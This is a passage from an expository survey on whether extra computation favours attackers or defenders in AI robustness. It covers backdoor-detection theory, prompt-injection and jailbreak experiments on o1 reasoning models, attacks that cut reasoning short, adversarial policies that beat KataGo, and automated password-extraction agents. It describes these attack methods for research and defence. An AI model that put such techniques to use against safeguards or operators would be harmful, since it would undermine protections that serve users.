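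It would take a proof to settle whether a scanner can reliably find backdoors in models from an untrusted supplier, because a scanner that found every backdoor in a contest might still miss one that nobody had thought to enter. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive ordinary training of the whole network. If someone proved that they can in the kinds of network people use, no scanner could be reliable against such a supplier, and buyers would have to depend on verified training or on removing backdoors they can't detect.

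## Whether more computation helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders can use more computation to train larger models, train them on more attacks, or let them reason longer about each input, while attackers can use it to search longer for attacks that work. As computing power gets cheaper for everyone, the side that benefits more from each extra unit should gradually gain an advantage.

To measure this, a researcher can fix an attack success rate, such as 2%, and find how much computation an attacker needs to reach it against stronger and stronger defences. If D is the defender's computation and A is the attacker's, a simple way to describe the results is

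A = c · D^s

where c and s are constants. If s is below 1, growth favours attackers. With s = 0.5, a defender who spends 100 times as much makes the attack only 10 times as expensive.

Growth in the defender's spending can favour attackers even while attacks still cost far more than defence. If an attack initially costs 1,000 times as much as the defence and s is 0.5, the defender's spending would have to grow a million-fold for the costs to be equal. The comparison also depends on which costs recur. Training is a one-time expense that protects every later input, while extra reasoning adds to the cost of every request. An attacker may have to pay again for each target, or may be able to reuse one attack many times.

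### One attack for all defenders, or one defence for all attackers

Gluch and colleagues study the general case, in which attackers may send any input. They measure resources by circuit size, the number of elementary logical operations a side can use. One side gets size S and its opponents get about √S. Gluch and colleagues prove that every classification task that a learner of size roughly √S can learn has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence, or both.

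In a transferable attack, an attacker of size S produces inputs without seeing any defender's model. Every defender of size about √S gets many of these inputs wrong and flags them as suspicious about as often as it flags ordinary inputs.

In an adversarial defence, a defender of size S publishes a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, along with a rule for flagging suspicious ones. Against every attacker of size about √S, either the model gets most of the attacker's inputs right, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

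It isn't obvious that every task must have one or the other, because each attack might fail against some defender, but a different defender each time. In the same way, every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to another move, but no move beats all the others. The proof solves this problem by using strategies that mix moves at random, as a good rock-paper-scissors player does.

The argument uses a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each cell holds the defender's score against that attacker, which counts both correct answers and the ability to tell the attacker's inputs from ordinary ones. By a standard result in game theory, the defender can guarantee a certain score by choosing columns at random in the right proportions, and the attacker can hold the defender to that score by doing the same with rows. A mixture of roughly √S circuits comes close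 enough to the best mixture. Each circuit has a size of about √S, so the whole mixture has a size of about √S × √S = S, which is why the theorem needs a quadratic gap.

If the guaranteed score is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If the score is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and uses the defender's mixture to check inputs. Depending on a secret coin toss, the check flags an input either when the mixture marks it as suspicious or when the mixture and the model give different answers.

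The theorem doesn't determine which of the two a given task has, and filling in a table of every possible circuit to find out is infeasible. Gluch and colleagues give an artificial example of each. In the task with a transferable attack, every input contains a public encryption key, a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the label is the value of the encrypted bit. The two bits match on ordinary inputs, so a model can read the label from the visible one. The attacker picks the visible bit at random. Without the private key, a defender with realistic computing power can't do noticeably better than guessing the label, and can't tell when the two bits differ.

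In one example of a task with a defence, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above an unknown threshold. The defender has seen that 390 has label 0 and 405 has label 1, but nothing in between. The defender's rule flags the numbers from 391 to 404, the only ones whose labels are uncertain. Any input that fools the model must be one of these, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't evade the rule. It flags only 1.4% of all possible inputs.

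*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* had proved a three-way version of the theorem. Its third possibility was a watermark, a hidden behaviour that a copier can't remove and that lets a model's owner prove a copy is theirs. Gluch and colleagues show that this possibility is unnecessary when the gap is quadratic. They also strengthen the guarantees. In one comparison, both theorems guarantee an attack that causes errors at least 10% of the time. The rate at which defenders flag the attack can differ from the ordinary rate by up to 80 percentage points under the earlier theorem, but by at most 1 point under the new one.

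The matching guarantee for the defender is still weak. Each attacker either causes errors less than 25% of the time or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule normally flagged 1% of inputs, an operator would need about 16 million inputs from the attacker to notice a change that small.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* offers a rule of thumb that a defender needs a computing budget of about T² to resist an attacker with budget T, if a defence exists at all. Ignoring constants, a defender who used 10^26 operations would have a guarantee only against attackers who use up to 10^13, which one modern AI chip can perform in well under a second. Gluch and colleagues consider their theorem good news either way, because a defender can either use the defence or stop looking for one. But a defender who doesn't know whether a defence exists can't yet do either with confidence.

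### Computing after the input arrives

The proof for classification requires each input to have only one right answer, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. A request for an essay or a program has many right answers, so two answers can differ without either being wrong. For tasks like these, Gluch and colleagues prove that a defender who computes after seeing the input can sometimes beat every fixed model.

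In their example, each question contains a record of one step of a long calculation that has no shortcuts, and a proof that somebody carried out the calculation up to that step. A valid answer to a question about step ℓ is a record of step ℓ + √ℓ or later. Half the questions are encrypted in a way that lets the defender continue the calculation without learning which step it has reached.

Suppose the defender has enough computation for a million steps during training. The published model can answer almost every ordinary question, because those come from early steps. The attacker asks an easy question and feeds each answer back in as the next question. After at most about 2,000 rounds, the attacker has a question from around step one million, which the model can't answer. The attacker then encrypts this question so that it looks like any other.

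A defender who can compute after receiving the question has a much easier job. The question already contains a record of step one million, so the defender needs only about 1,000 more steps.

This task has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether a larger gap would guarantee that every generative task has one or the other. They also show that late computation can't give this kind of advantage in classification, because the defender could build the extra computation into the flagging rule.

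The result only loosely supports the idea that language models might resist attacks better if they reasoned for longer. It relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and the successful defender runs a separate calculation instead of reasoning with the trained model.

### Longer reasoning in language models

OpenAI had already tested the idea on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The experiments varied how long the models reasoned, with no extra training against attacks.

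In one set of tests, a model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a passage in the prompt written by an attacker. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model that learned from its failures and could try up to 25 times. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the rate fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings.

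Forty people then attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. The levels are identified only by the numbers 1 to 5, so the figures don't show how much computation it took to about double the number of attempts needed.

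Longer reasoning did little against attackers who wanted harmful information. They could reword a request until answering it broke no clear rule, and they usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the standard they used to grade its answers. Longer reasoning can help a model apply clear rules more reliably, but it can't settle what a vague rule was supposed to mean.

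Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One attack got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to mislead, though an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest level of computation, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning than in typical runs, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning made smaller, freely available models more robust, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust. A longer text has more places for something harmful or secret to appear. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000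 steps about 63% of the time.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. It proposes that reasoning works better when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, adversarial training makes longer reasoning more effective, and reasoning alone may do little against an unfamiliar attack.

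The operator also pays for longer reasoning on every request. If ten requests in a million are attacks, doubling the reasoning doubles the cost of all million requests and perhaps doubles the work needed for the ten attacks. That isn't worthwhile if security is the only benefit, but longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too. An operator can also reserve the longest reasoning for risky actions, such as payments.

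### Larger models and more adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how much computation attack and defence require. It used language models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The main attack used the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to each message.

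Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest one in the same family. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took enough extra computation that the total was higher.

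Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate on spam. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size, so when both sides doubled their computation, the attacks succeeded more often. But larger models did better for a given amount of defensive computation. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it.

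The defender's position also looks better when we consider the number of attacks. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation on each message succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender needed to do this training only once, and an attacker would use as much computation on ten messages.

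But the protection didn't extend to every new attack. The models had trained on attacks at the end of a message. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker's text came slightly earlier, but no model did when it came at the beginning. A defender may therefore have to train again for each new kind of attack, and the measured exponent doesn't account for that extra computation.

Image classifiers have also improved with more computation. Zaremba and colleagues describe AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a model with about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. On ImageNet photographs, the model scored 71% under attack with a budget of 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work, and 83.9% on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the certified accuracy of *LipNeXt* have improved with scale too. But Howe and colleagues report that two studies of scaling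 laws for robust image classifiers both concluded that scale alone isn't a full solution.

### A Go program that beats people and loses to a trick

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, is far stronger than any human player. It ought to be unusually hard to exploit, because it learned by playing against itself and an attacker can only make legal moves.

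In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first program tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Giving KataGo a simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

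They then trained another program against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new program won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is enough for KataGo to play well above human level.

The second program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It often predicts victory with more than 99% confidence until one move before it loses the stones. The attacking program is otherwise weak and loses to amateurs.

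People can use the same strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacking program's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Discovering the attack took a lot of computation, but anyone who understands it can now reuse it without any more.

More search helped KataGo, but it took a great deal of computation. Without the passing rule, the attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, 82% when it used a million and 72% when it used ten million. The highest setting takes about 2,400 times as much computation per move as the lowest, or more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

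In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The original attack then won none of 50 games against a later version. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that version running 4,096 steps of search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

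| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | A different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
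| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, and the long-ring attack won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search. But making that attack took less than 5% as much computation as making the defended program, and the attack that won 42% of games took 26% as much. A person would find the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to deal with, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

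*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the old and new designs was much less vulnerable to an existing ring attack, which had succeeded about 70% of the time. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo version they tested themselves is from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to current versions.

### When AI systems search for the attacks

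During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to find attacks would let a defender train against many more of them. Faster methods of finding attacks could therefore help defenders as well as attackers.

Language models have begun to do some of this work. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, wrote programs to extract a password from another model through seven increasingly strict levels of defence. It built on an archive of earlier programs, but had trouble combining tricks that worked on different levels. More recent agents, such as those in *Claudini*, have outperformed existing attack methods. Defenders also use automated search, as OpenAI does for its browser agent.

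An automated attacker can tell from one run whether an attack worked. An automated defender can confirm that a repair stops a known attack, but that is weak evidence that it will stop the next variation. On the other hand, a developer can search for attacks before release. Whether this is enough depends on how well each repair works against attacks the search didn't find. Nine rounds of repair weren't enough for KataGo.

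### Measuring the costs on current models

The most useful experiment would repeat Howe and colleagues' measurements on current language-model agents. Researchers would train models of several sizes with different amounts of defensive computation, then let attackers adapt to each one with budgets from a few dollars to millions. They would measure how much attackers must spend to reach a given success rate, separately for familiar attacks and for kinds the defender had never trained on. The comparison should count extra reasoning on ordinary requests, failed attempts and any loss of accuracy, and it should spread the attacker's spending over every target on which an attack works.

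Growth in computing power would favour defenders if s were above 1 for unfamiliar attacks, or if larger models kept increasing the computation attacks need relative to defence. It would favour attackers if s stayed below 1 and larger models brought no improvement. The answer may differ between tasks, as the theorem for classification allows, so a practical way to tell which tasks have a defence would be more useful to operators than a single average across tasks.
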